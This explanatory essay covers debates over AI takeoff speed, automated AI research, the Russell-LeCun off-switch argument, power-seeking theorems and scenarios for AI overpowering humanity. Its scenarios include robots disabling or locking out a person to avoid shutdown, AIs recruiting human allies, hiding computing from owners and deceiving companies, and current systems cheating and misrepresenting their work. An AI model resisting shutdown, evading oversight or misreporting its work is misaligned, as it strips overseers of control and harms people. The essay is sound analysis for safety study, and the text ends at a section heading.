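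Later in the debate, Yudkowsky explained why he thought Engelbart's project wasn't recursive enough. A mouse and a text editor save a researcher time, but they don't improve the brain, which does the hard part of the work. If a fifth of the job is typing, filing and looking things up, perfect tools would let the researcher do at most 25 per cent more. An AI that can rewrite its own program can improve the part that does the thinking, then use the improved part to look for the next improvement.

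Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about whether an AI that works on itself is one more tool in Hanson's long history or the first exception to it. Engelbart's work is a good test of what happens when people get better tools and keep the same brains, but it can't settle what would happen if the brains improved too. But Yudkowsky had no example of a machine improving itself in this way, and a self-improving AI might still need thousands of small insights that it could get only by trying things out.

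### The size of one exponent

Suppose that *I* measures how intelligent an AI is, and that the AI does its own research. The simplest equation for recursive self-improvement is

d*I*/d*t* = *I*ʳ

The left side is the speed at which the AI improves. The exponent *r* is how strongly the AI's current intelligence affects that speed. When *I* doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2ʳ. Better researchers work faster, which raises *r*, but easy discoveries run out and experiments take time no matter who runs them, which lowers it.

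If the AI starts at a level of 1, the results are:

| *r* | Time until the level first doubles | Level after ten time units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0.69 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | infinite at 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | infinite at 1 |

If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if it is above 1, each takes less time than the one before. No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so if the equation gives an infinite level, some physical limit must make it wrong before that point.

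Yudkowsky argued that a process feeding back on itself in this way would probably either die away or explode. He correctly noted that steady growth requires *r* to be almost exactly 1, and he saw no reason why it should be. But "dying away" is misleading for values slightly below 1. At 0.9, each doubling takes only 7 per cent longer than the last, and the AI still becomes about a thousand times as intelligent in ten time units, which people living through it might well call an explosion.

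Nobody knows *r*, and early progress is little help in estimating it. The first doubling takes 0.72 time units at *r* = 0.9 and 0.67 at *r* = 1.1, so telling them apart would take very good measurements. No such measurements exist, because there is no agreed scale of intelligence, and the exponent depends on the scale. If *r* is 1, someone who records the logarithm of *I* instead of *I* will see a straight line rather than exponential growth. The exponent may also change over time. Past progress doesn't isolate the effect of the AI either, because companies were hiring more people and buying more computers at the same time.

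The equation also doesn't specify the length of its time unit, which is how long the AI would take to double its level if it kept improving at its starting speed. A hard takeoff requires a fast start as well as a high exponent. An AI with *r* = 2 runs away after one time unit, so people would have most of five years to notice if the unit is five years, but at most a week if it is a week.

### Evidence from 2026

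In 2008 neither Goertzel nor Hanson could point to an AI that did much AI research. By 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that built them. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the share of its research work AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision had risen from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

That is a remarkable rise for five months, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also isn't a measurement of *r*. If AI now does 26 per cent of a fixed list of tasks instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the company finishes the list 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would finish ten times as fast, so most of the speedup comes as AI's share approaches 100 per cent. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers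 think such work is the beginning of the feedback loop Good described. Others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers faster without starting such a loop.

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tried with eight co-authors to work out how strong the loop is. Their paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), rejects Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, because new ideas may become harder to find. In their model, AI progress keeps speeding up even without growth in human researchers or computer hardware if an exponent like *r* is above 1. From farming to semiconductors, the exponent has been well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more researchers. AI might be different,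 because better AI can do some of the extra research.

In their rough calculation, the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level falls by about two-thirds each year, so training methods become about three times as efficient. They assume that research effort, counting both people and the computers used for experiments, has also tripled each year. On these figures, each doubling of efficiency takes about a doubling of effort.

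The loop sustains itself only if doubling AI's training efficiency also doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. If each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, the loop barely sustains itself. They estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent to research productivity since companies began using AI agents to write code. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive, and people and hardware have to supply the rest.

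So the loop was not sustaining itself, though they think it was getting stronger. The 9 per cent figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Such reports ranged from 1.4 times as productive in one survey to about four times at Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues say the sizes of these gains are hard to interpret.

The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across all stages of development grows tenfold a year. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold growth for the initial training of the largest models, raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on how much the companies spend on running AI systems that do research. The companies could settle part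 of this argument by publishing their accounts.

Two weeks later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) took that possibility more seriously. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold, but they expect AI to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. A single company, which now employs thousands of researchers, could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its computers.

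They cite estimates that the return to research effort in three areas of AI lies between 1.2 and 1.9. Fully automated research would speed up if this return were above 1. The return is different from the exponent in the equation above, though both have a threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate their own version of the return at about 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the higher estimates held and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times its 2026 pace within about a year and a half.

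Several things could hinder an intelligence explosion. Discoveries may get harder, and some tasks may resist automation. A training run can take three months or more, however clever the researcher. Computing power may be the most serious limit. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether experiments must grow in this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says more generally that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself".

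Explosive progress in AI research might also stay confined to that field. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skill of improving algorithms from the broad skills that matter in the rest of the economy. A computer can test a change to a program in minutes, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. An AI could therefore become superhuman at designing AI while improving much more slowly at other things, including some it would need to overpower people.

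So far the record fits Hanson's account better than Yudkowsky's. Progress has been fairly smooth, and it has come from many people in several companies using rapidly growing resources. But Hanson's argument relied on human brains remaining the part that doesn't improve, and the companies are now trying to replace that part. The record also doesn't show whether rivals would be able to catch up with a leading company. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, though the spread of the technology might prevent this.

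Dong Jing (2026), in an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported a post by Hinton on 3 October. Hinton wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon. They changed their estimate of the date after seeing what the machines could do, and needed no new insight to understand Good's argument.

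### Learning from artificial toddlers

Goertzel's plan depends on how much time there is. He wanted to build early general AIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study the ethics of these AIs as well as their intelligence, and use the results to develop a solid theory. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies.

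Believers in the Scary Idea objected that one of the toddler-like AIs might take off before anyone had learned enough. That hasn't happened with the early systems of the 2020s, although hundreds of millions of people have used them. Researchers have learned a good deal from these systems. Chan and colleagues report, for example, that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which would have been hard to discover from theory alone.

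The theory Goertzel hoped for hasn't appeared. Chan and colleagues write that people still don't know how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Lessons from weak systems may also not apply to strong ones. Hibbard's machine, for example, would please people only until it had an easier way to collect smiles. This matters less in a slow takeoff, because each generation of AI is only slightly stronger than the last one people studied. In a fast takeoff, researchers may still be studying one generation when its successors are already running.

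In Goertzel's plan, humanity would make its decision only once the theory was ready. The 2026 paper argues that governments should prepare beforehand, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. The proposals in a summary of the paper by GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, include a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities and a way to shut down risky experiments. A pause was also a possible outcome of Goertzel's plan, but in the same essay he wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, and he didn't explain who would carry out the pause.

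## Russell and LeCun on the robot that fetches coffee, 2019

Goertzel and Hanson doubted that a machine could become powerful overnight, while Yann LeCun doubted that a powerful machine would have any reason to turn on people. He had helped develop the neural networks that recognise images, and was Facebook's chief AI scientist when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on *Scientific American*'s website in September 2019.

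LeCun and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. They saw intelligence as only a means to an end, like horns or claws. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, they argued, but AI never went through natural selection and has whatever goals people set for it. Elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet female Asian elephants have no clear dominance hierarchy, and LeCun and Zador thought the urge to dominate had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They wrote that even if superintelligent robots fought a world war, humans would command them.

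This is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes conscious and wants to rule, but not to Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that pursue exactly the purpose people gave them. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and LessWrong has a transcript of the argument that followed, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter called Elliot Olds was the first to raise the problem, writing that a machine told to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown because it couldn't make money once it was off.

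### The coffee calculation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, then offered a proof. He used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a machine moves between states, chooses an action in each and collects rewards. In Russell's example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing that button, although the robot has no built-in hatred or survival instinct.

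Let *V* be the reward for delivering the coffee, and *p* the chance that the person switches the robot off first. The robot's expected reward is (1 − *p*)*V* if it leaves the person alone and *V* if it disables them. Disabling the person therefore raises its expected reward by *pV*, which is positive for any *p* above zero, however small.

Suppose the designers add a penalty *c* for disabling anyone. The robot then disables the person only if *pV* is greater than *c*. With *p* = 0.05, *c* = 1 and *V* = 1, *pV* is 0.05 and the robot leaves the person alone. With *V* = 100, *pV* is 5 and the robot disables the person despite the penalty.

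The calculation partly supports adding safeguards. Since *p* can't be more than 1, a penalty larger than *V* always works, no matter how likely the person is to reach for the switch. But to set that penalty, designers have to know how much reward is at stake, and that amount can change even if nobody touches the safeguard. A robot that earns one point per cup has 1 point at stake when it makes one cup, and 100 when someone orders 100 cups for a conference.

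A penalty also covers only the action it names. Suppose the robot could instead lock the person out of the room, which works just as well and loses it only 0.2 points for the time taken. At *V* = 100, disabling the person leaves it 4 points ahead, and locking the door leaves it 4.8 points ahead. Raising the penalty for disabling people to 10 doesn't change the score for locking the door. The designers can penalise that too, and then hiding the switch, and so on, but each time the robot takes the best option that remains. Adding safeguards one at a time can make a machine safe if the designers can tolerate the failures that show them which safeguards are missing.

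### Who would be so foolish?

LeCun accepted the logic and wrote that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but he thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines and still give them moronic objectives without safeguards. He compared Russell's point to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which he said was true, but nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

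Russell had already told *Vanity Fair* that a machine would obviously have a reason to preserve itself. So both men thought the danger in the toy example was plain, and Olds had explained it in a few sentences without mathematics. Russell and LeCun disagreed about whether competent builders would avoid it.

LeCun gave five reasons why they would, or why it wouldn't matter much if they didn't. His first was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is correct, because it then has no reward left to lose. But this doesn't protect anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives, and many useful jobs, such as running a power grid, never finish.

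His second reason was that any sane designer would put safeguards in the objective, and his third was that they would include a way to add more later. The second faces the problem of the locked door. The third faces the same problem as the off switch, because a robot that will earn fewer points after its designers change its objective has a reason to stop them. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 philosophy paper, that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. But a machine built to maximise its present score will avoid the change whether or not rationality requires it to.

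LeCun's fourth reason was that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. The fifth was that people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He thought the second machine would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Russell found this terrifying. Bengio took Russell's concern to be that the defensive machines would have weapons and might also have the wrong objectives. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than an army, with authority only over other AI systems. But a specialised machine has an advantage only within its speciality, and a general machine might be able to choose another kind of contest.

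Zador also challenged the example by asking who had decided that disabling the human was the best plan, since other people might retaliate. Russell answered that it was the best plan in the model he had defined, and that changing the model changes the answer. Both were right. If disabling the person leads others to stop the robot with probability *r*, the robot gains (*p* − *r*)*V* instead of *pV*. A weak robot faces a high *r*, so it has good reason not to disable the person. This protection shrinks as machines become better at avoiding retaliation.

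Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have countless gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell said he wanted to avoid that too. People would be alive but unable to turn the robot off, and so unable to correct it.

### Facebook as a test case

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who sided with LeCun on this point, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share human values. Russell replied that people do it all the time. The textbook method of building AI assumes that the designer knows the objective and fixes it in advance, as with social media systems that maximise clicks.

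LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point. He argued that Facebook's system wasn't very intelligent but was very powerful because it reached billions of people every day, and that competent engineers had given it the wrong objective. LeCun thought this was unremarkable, because engineers had noticed bad side effects and corrected them.

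The story is evidence for both claims. The mistake happened at LeCun's own company, which counts against the reply that nobody would be so foolish. Facebook was able to correct it, as LeCun said, but its software was no more able to resist correction than OpenAI's flattering chatbot was in 2025. Richard Mallah, another participant, pointed out that there are too many exceptions to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough, which is a reason to expect more such mistakes.

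LeCun said that existential threats have to be designed to be threats. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, he wrote, but they maximise profit, and they outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. LeCun argued that companies supported his own view because societies have used laws to correct the objectives of powerful organisations for thousands of years, though he conceded that this sometimes fails.

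Bengio, who later became much more worried about AI, acted as mediator. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing the 7.7 billion people then alive means 7.7 million deaths on average, so even someone who shared LeCun's optimism might want a lot of safety research.

Bengio also gave a technical reason for caution about LeCun's suggestion that, if machines became too clever for people to set their objectives, equally powerful machines could do it. LeCun had compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another judges whether they look real. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other network trains against it, the other network ends up producing a single kind of output that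 the judge rates highly. This failure is real but harmless, and it resembles that of the hypothetical machine that fills the galaxy with smiley faces.

LeCun eventually listed points he hoped they agreed on. He said nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. He also complained that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". He said AI systems in 2019 learned before release and then did their task without pursuing any objective of their own. This complaint became much weaker once companies began to release AI agents that plan and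 carry out long tasks.

### From coffee to almost any goal

Russell's robot is one case of a general thesis called instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would develop the same basic drives. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the thesis in 2012. He argued that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

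In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the question mathematically. They cited the Facebook debate and the article by LeCun and Zador, who thought such worries came from treating machines like people. The version that appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021 proves that the tendency to seek power can arise without human-like instincts.

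The proof holds the machine's surroundings fixed and counts the goals for which the best plan avoids shutdown. Suppose that a robot must end up permanently in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the hall. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six orders, and "off" gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the best plan avoids shutdown. If there are 99 states besides "off", the best plan avoids shutdown in 99 per cent of the orders.

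Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well the machine could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a machine stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, one that can choose between two permanent states gets 2/3, and one that can choose among *n* gets *n*/(*n* + 1). More options therefore give the machine more power in this sense. The main theorems extend the counting argument to more complicated surroundings. If one set of options contains a copy of another, then for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

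These results rest on the strong assumptions that the machine's world has a finite number of states, that the machine can see which state it is in, and that it always makes the best possible choice. The broadest result on shutdown applies to a machine that maximises its average reward over an endless future, so it doesn't cover LeCun's robot, whose task ends after it brings one cup. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such machines would take resources from others, and they write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent machines will seek power. They also grant, as LeCun argued in less technical language, that designers usually try to specify good rewards rather than picking them at random.

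In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, one of his co-authors, extended the argument to machines that make imperfect choices and can't see everything. They found that the argument depends on being able to point the same decision-making process at many different goals. Turner nevertheless came to think that the first paper was seriously mistaken in treating reward as what a trained machine tries to get. Engineers use reward to adjust a neural network during training, and the finished network may pursue something else. If so, counting possible rewards isn't the same as counting the goals that real systems are likely to have. Turner also wrote that a critic had been right to tell him, years earlier, that it was misguided to think about perfect choices at all. He still thought the theorems were informative about machines that plan towards some internal goal. By September 2024 he was less gloomy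 about the technical problem and worried mostly about people misusing AI.

### The philosophers' objections

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objected to the inference that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would be useful. He notes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and might fail. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on its drawbacks and the alternatives as well as its benefits. A superintelligent machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to accumulate resources first, since that would delay the milk.

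Gallow then asked what a perfectly rational machine would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. The biases he did find are modest, because they make an option more likely than if the machine chose at random, but not necessarily more likely than all the other options combined. He concluded that they give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

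Gallow's example of the milk robot doesn't refute Russell's argument about the coffee robot, because nobody is threatening to switch off the milk robot. If someone were, Russell's calculation would apply to it. But Gallow shows that the calculation doesn't establish a general law about every goal in every situation.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument needs a much stronger claim than its defenders establish. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that machines would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would disempower humanity to get it.

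He also showed that the counting argument can lead to the opposite conclusion. He replaced the single state "off" with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 900 states and the rest of the world has 99, the top-ranked state is in Dreamland in about 90 per cent of the possible orderings of the states by reward. By the earlier reasoning, most machines would go there. So either people can prevent disaster by telling machines about Dreamland, or a sophisticated machine would regard counting sheep as much the same as being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the machine would do.

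This is a serious objection to predicting behaviour by counting goals. It is weaker against the coffee example, where the goal is given. Russell's robot would rob the bank because it has none of Thorstad's other values. Whether real machines would have those values depends on their builders, which is what Russell and LeCun were arguing about.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about the builders. Russell had imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Engineers may no longer need to write out goals as crudely as Russell's examples assume. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do with the power to act, as the same model's flattery of its users showed.

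### A machine that isn't sure what people want

Russell didn't think anyone could work out the right objective in advance and install it. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about their objective and that leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear. In 2017 he and three colleagues had analysed how such a machine would treat its off switch.

Suppose the robot's aim is to do what the person wants, and it thinks its plan has an 80 per cent chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 20 per cent chance of losing them 20. If it disables the person and goes ahead, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If it leaves the person free to switch it off, and the person does so only when the plan is bad, it expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. Unlike the coffee robot, which loses by leaving the person in control, this robot gains 4 points because the person knows something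 it doesn't.

The advantage depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, leaving them in control is worth 8 − 12*e* points, which is more than 4 only if they are wrong less than a third of the time. The advantage also depends on the robot remaining unsure. If the robot is 99 per cent confident that its plan is good, it does better by overriding anyone who is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. Overriding them may be reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but a robot that is mistaken about what people want can be just as confident, and it would then ignore the switch when people most need it.

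So the remedy moves the difficulty from writing the right objective to building a machine with the right amount of uncertainty about its objective. The machine must also infer what people want from their behavior, which brings back the problem Hibbard met when he tried to base his machine on people's present values. Bengio liked the approach and thought a machine should act cautiously and avoid actions that might hurt people.

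LeCun also wanted machines that people could correct, with part of the objective left open to training. But his machine would treat its objective as final until somebody changed it. Russell's would use the correction as information about what its objective was all along, which gives it an incentive to accept the correction.

### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun still believes that designers can build safety in, and he calls his proposed design objective-driven AI. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, a 2026 blog post, quotes a description of a system built so that it must fulfil the goal people give it and obey its safety guardrails. In *Learning Abstractions*, a 2026 interview in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun spoke with pride about car safety systems that are now mandatory in Europe, and credited them with reducing frontal collisions by 40 per cent. His remark about brakes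 shows the same faith in engineering. However, car makers had a century of accidents to learn from, none of which could have killed everyone.

In the coffee calculation, an unbreakable guardrail works like an infinite penalty. No reward is large enough to justify disabling the person, even if the robot is asked for 100 cups instead of one. That improves on a penalty of 1, but a guardrail against disabling people doesn't cover locking the door. A broader guardrail against interfering with human control works only if the machine classifies locking the door as interference.

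The guardrail also needs a threshold. A robot that crosses a kitchen has some tiny chance of knocking someone over, so a robot forbidden to take any risk of harm couldn't move. The designers might let it consider any plan with less than a one-in-a-million chance of hurting someone, but the robot has to estimate that chance itself. If it searches millions of plans for the one that scores best, it will tend to find plans that look safe only because its estimate is wrong.

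## By what means an AI could kill people

Russell's coffee robot could get rid of the person who threatened to switch it off because the example gave it a button that would do this. A real machine would have to find its own means, and warnings about AI often skip this step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for instance, goes from an AI that disempowers humanity to probable extinction in a single sentence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that people who discuss a sudden loss of control tend to give few concrete scenarios because they focus on preventing a superintelligence or making its goals safe. The paper's own diagram of the event has three boxes: a superintelligent AI, bioweapons and drones, and human extinction.

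In his review of the arguments, *Set Sail For Fail?*, the blogger José Luis Ricón also found much less about how an AI would win than about why its goals might be wrong. He suspected that many writers assumed a superintelligence would always find a way, which makes it seem pointless to ask how. But that assumption won't persuade anyone who doubts that a way exists.

### Three outcomes

An AI might kill a few developers, overpower humanity or kill everyone, and these differ enormously in difficulty.

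To kill a few developers, a machine needs either control of one dangerous object, such as a car or a factory robot, or the help of one willing person. Software has already wrecked machinery. Stuxnet, which Ricón mentions, made Iran's uranium centrifuges tear themselves apart. A machine that killed ten of its engineers would literally have destroyed its creators, but everyone else would then have a strong reason to switch it off.

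To overpower humanity, an AI must permanently prevent anyone from switching it off. Policy analysts usually mean something less than this by "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term whenever human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, so the loss could be temporary. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems couldn't make humanity lose control without first getting much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

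Overpowering people doesn't require killing most of them. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, gives an example in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. At the same rate, about a million deaths would make the whole world give in. But German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, roughly seven times as large a share of the population, and Britain fought on.

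An AI might also gain power without violence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes people handing more and more decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back. Delegation alone doesn't cause this, since people may still be able to replace the machines or change the arrangement. A co-author of a paper on this kind of gradual disempowerment, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks it could end in extinction just as a sudden attack could.

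Killing everyone is far harder than killing a million people. An AI that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would leave about 8 million people alive, scattered over every inhabited continent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an argument for extinction has to explain why all attempts to intervene, adapt and survive would fail, not just give evidence of a terrible disaster. People often blur these outcomes when they talk about "doom". Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

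### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky doubted in 2011 that the Singularity Institute's work would help, but he later became much more worried about AI. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argued that AI systems wouldn't have to be smarter than people to overpower them. Leaving aside why they might try, he asked readers to suppose that people build AIs about as good as humans at research and planning, and that these AIs work together to overthrow humanity.

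Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so developers who train the first human-level AI can then use the same computers to run many copies of it. Karnofsky estimated that the computers could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He took his figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036.

Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so a copy uses 3.2 × 10²¹ operations a year, and 10³⁰ operations are enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate was more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and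 look for ways to run more copies on each one.

The result depends on how much computing each copy needs. Many AI systems of the mid-2020s work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing. If a human-level AI needed 100 times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, the same computers could run only a few million copies. They would still outnumber the US armed forces, but the argument from numbers would be much weaker.

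People could also turn off the computers. Karnofsky agreed that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he thought they would find a way round it. They might use money, threats or promises to recruit human allies, who would rent property and computers that nobody else knew the AIs were using. They might also deceive a company into thinking its machines were doing the company's work. Once they had somewhere safe to operate, they could build up weapons and robots until people hesitated to attack them, as countries hesitate to attack a well-armed neighbour.

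Ricón thought it would be hard for an AI to hide. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, and he expected a general AI to need much more. He concluded that it would have to run in large data centres, most of which belong to a few companies that guard them fairly well. Carl Shulman, who reviewed Ricón's essay, replied that an AI might seize much of a data centre's computing power without the owners noticing. Another reviewer sent Ricón a paper about a simulation of training large models on computers in different places. With the computers spread over eight cities on three continents, training took only 3.5 times as long as in a data centre.

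Karnofsky's argument depends more on his assumption that the AIs would work together than on the number of copies. If half of them helped people, the attackers would face an equally large and capable population of AIs. Copies of one model might well share a goal, but models from rival companies might not. Karnofsky answered that a balance of power between companies is no protection if the AIs are willing to coordinate against everyone, which is true but doesn't show that they would be willing. He also thought people would probably see some warning signs, but he doubted that these would save them, because civil wars and revolutions also give some warning and then break out quickly.

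Ricón reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He assumed that there would be no great scientific discoveries left to make, no molecular machines and no AI more persuasive than the best human con man. He then imagined an organisation like Google whose employees could share thoughts directly, remember whatever they liked and think 100 times as fast as other people. He thought such an organisation could endanger humanity if it had enough time. He added that an AI's power depends on its surroundings. It could do very little in seventeenth-century London, but in the twenty-first century it can rent computers and impersonate people by video.

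Both arguments make it plausible that AIs could overpower people without being superintelligent, but they don't show that everyone would die. Karnofsky used "defeat" to mean that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained".

### Molecular machines

In the 2022 version of Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, which Ricón quotes, an AI with internet access pays or tricks someone into making a first generation of tiny machines out of biological molecules. That generation builds a better one, which copies itself using sunlight and air, spreads around the world and kills everyone at about the same time. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound because he expected a real superintelligence to think of something better.

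If this worked, the AI would need no army or human allies, and remote communities would be no safer than cities. But nobody has built such machines, and physicists and chemists object that even a very clever designer would need slow experiments to design them.

Nobody can calculate exactly how a large group of atoms will behave. Under quantum mechanics, a full description of 50 particles with two possible states each takes 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 10¹⁵, and each extra particle doubles the total. Researchers instead use approximations, which are often good but sometimes wrong, and it takes an experiment to find out. If a design needs 200 week-long rounds of experiments, each based on the results of the last, the work takes almost four years. A cleverer researcher who needed only 20 rounds would still take almost five months. More laboratories wouldn't help as long as each round had to wait for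 the previous one.

titotal (2023), a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, examined the scenario in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* with advice on the experimental side from Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham. He looked at how far the research had got and how much machine learning might speed it up, and he doubted that an AI could invent such machines quickly. When critics objected, he said he had investigated one method and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

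Even a finished design would face other obstacles. *grey goo is unlikely* notes that large temperature differences can't be maintained over tiny distances, so a microscopic machine can't melt its building material as a 3D printer does. A machine that copies itself also needs a supply of the materials it is made of. Even algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron, and machines made of something rarer would have more trouble.

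AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Ricón notes that it works out in hours what a person could not work out by thinking about the chemistry. AI can therefore replace some experiments. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over about fifty years, and no such collection exists for machines that nobody has made. The objection shows that the AI would probably need years of laboratory work, during which people might notice something, but not that the machines are impossible.

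### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

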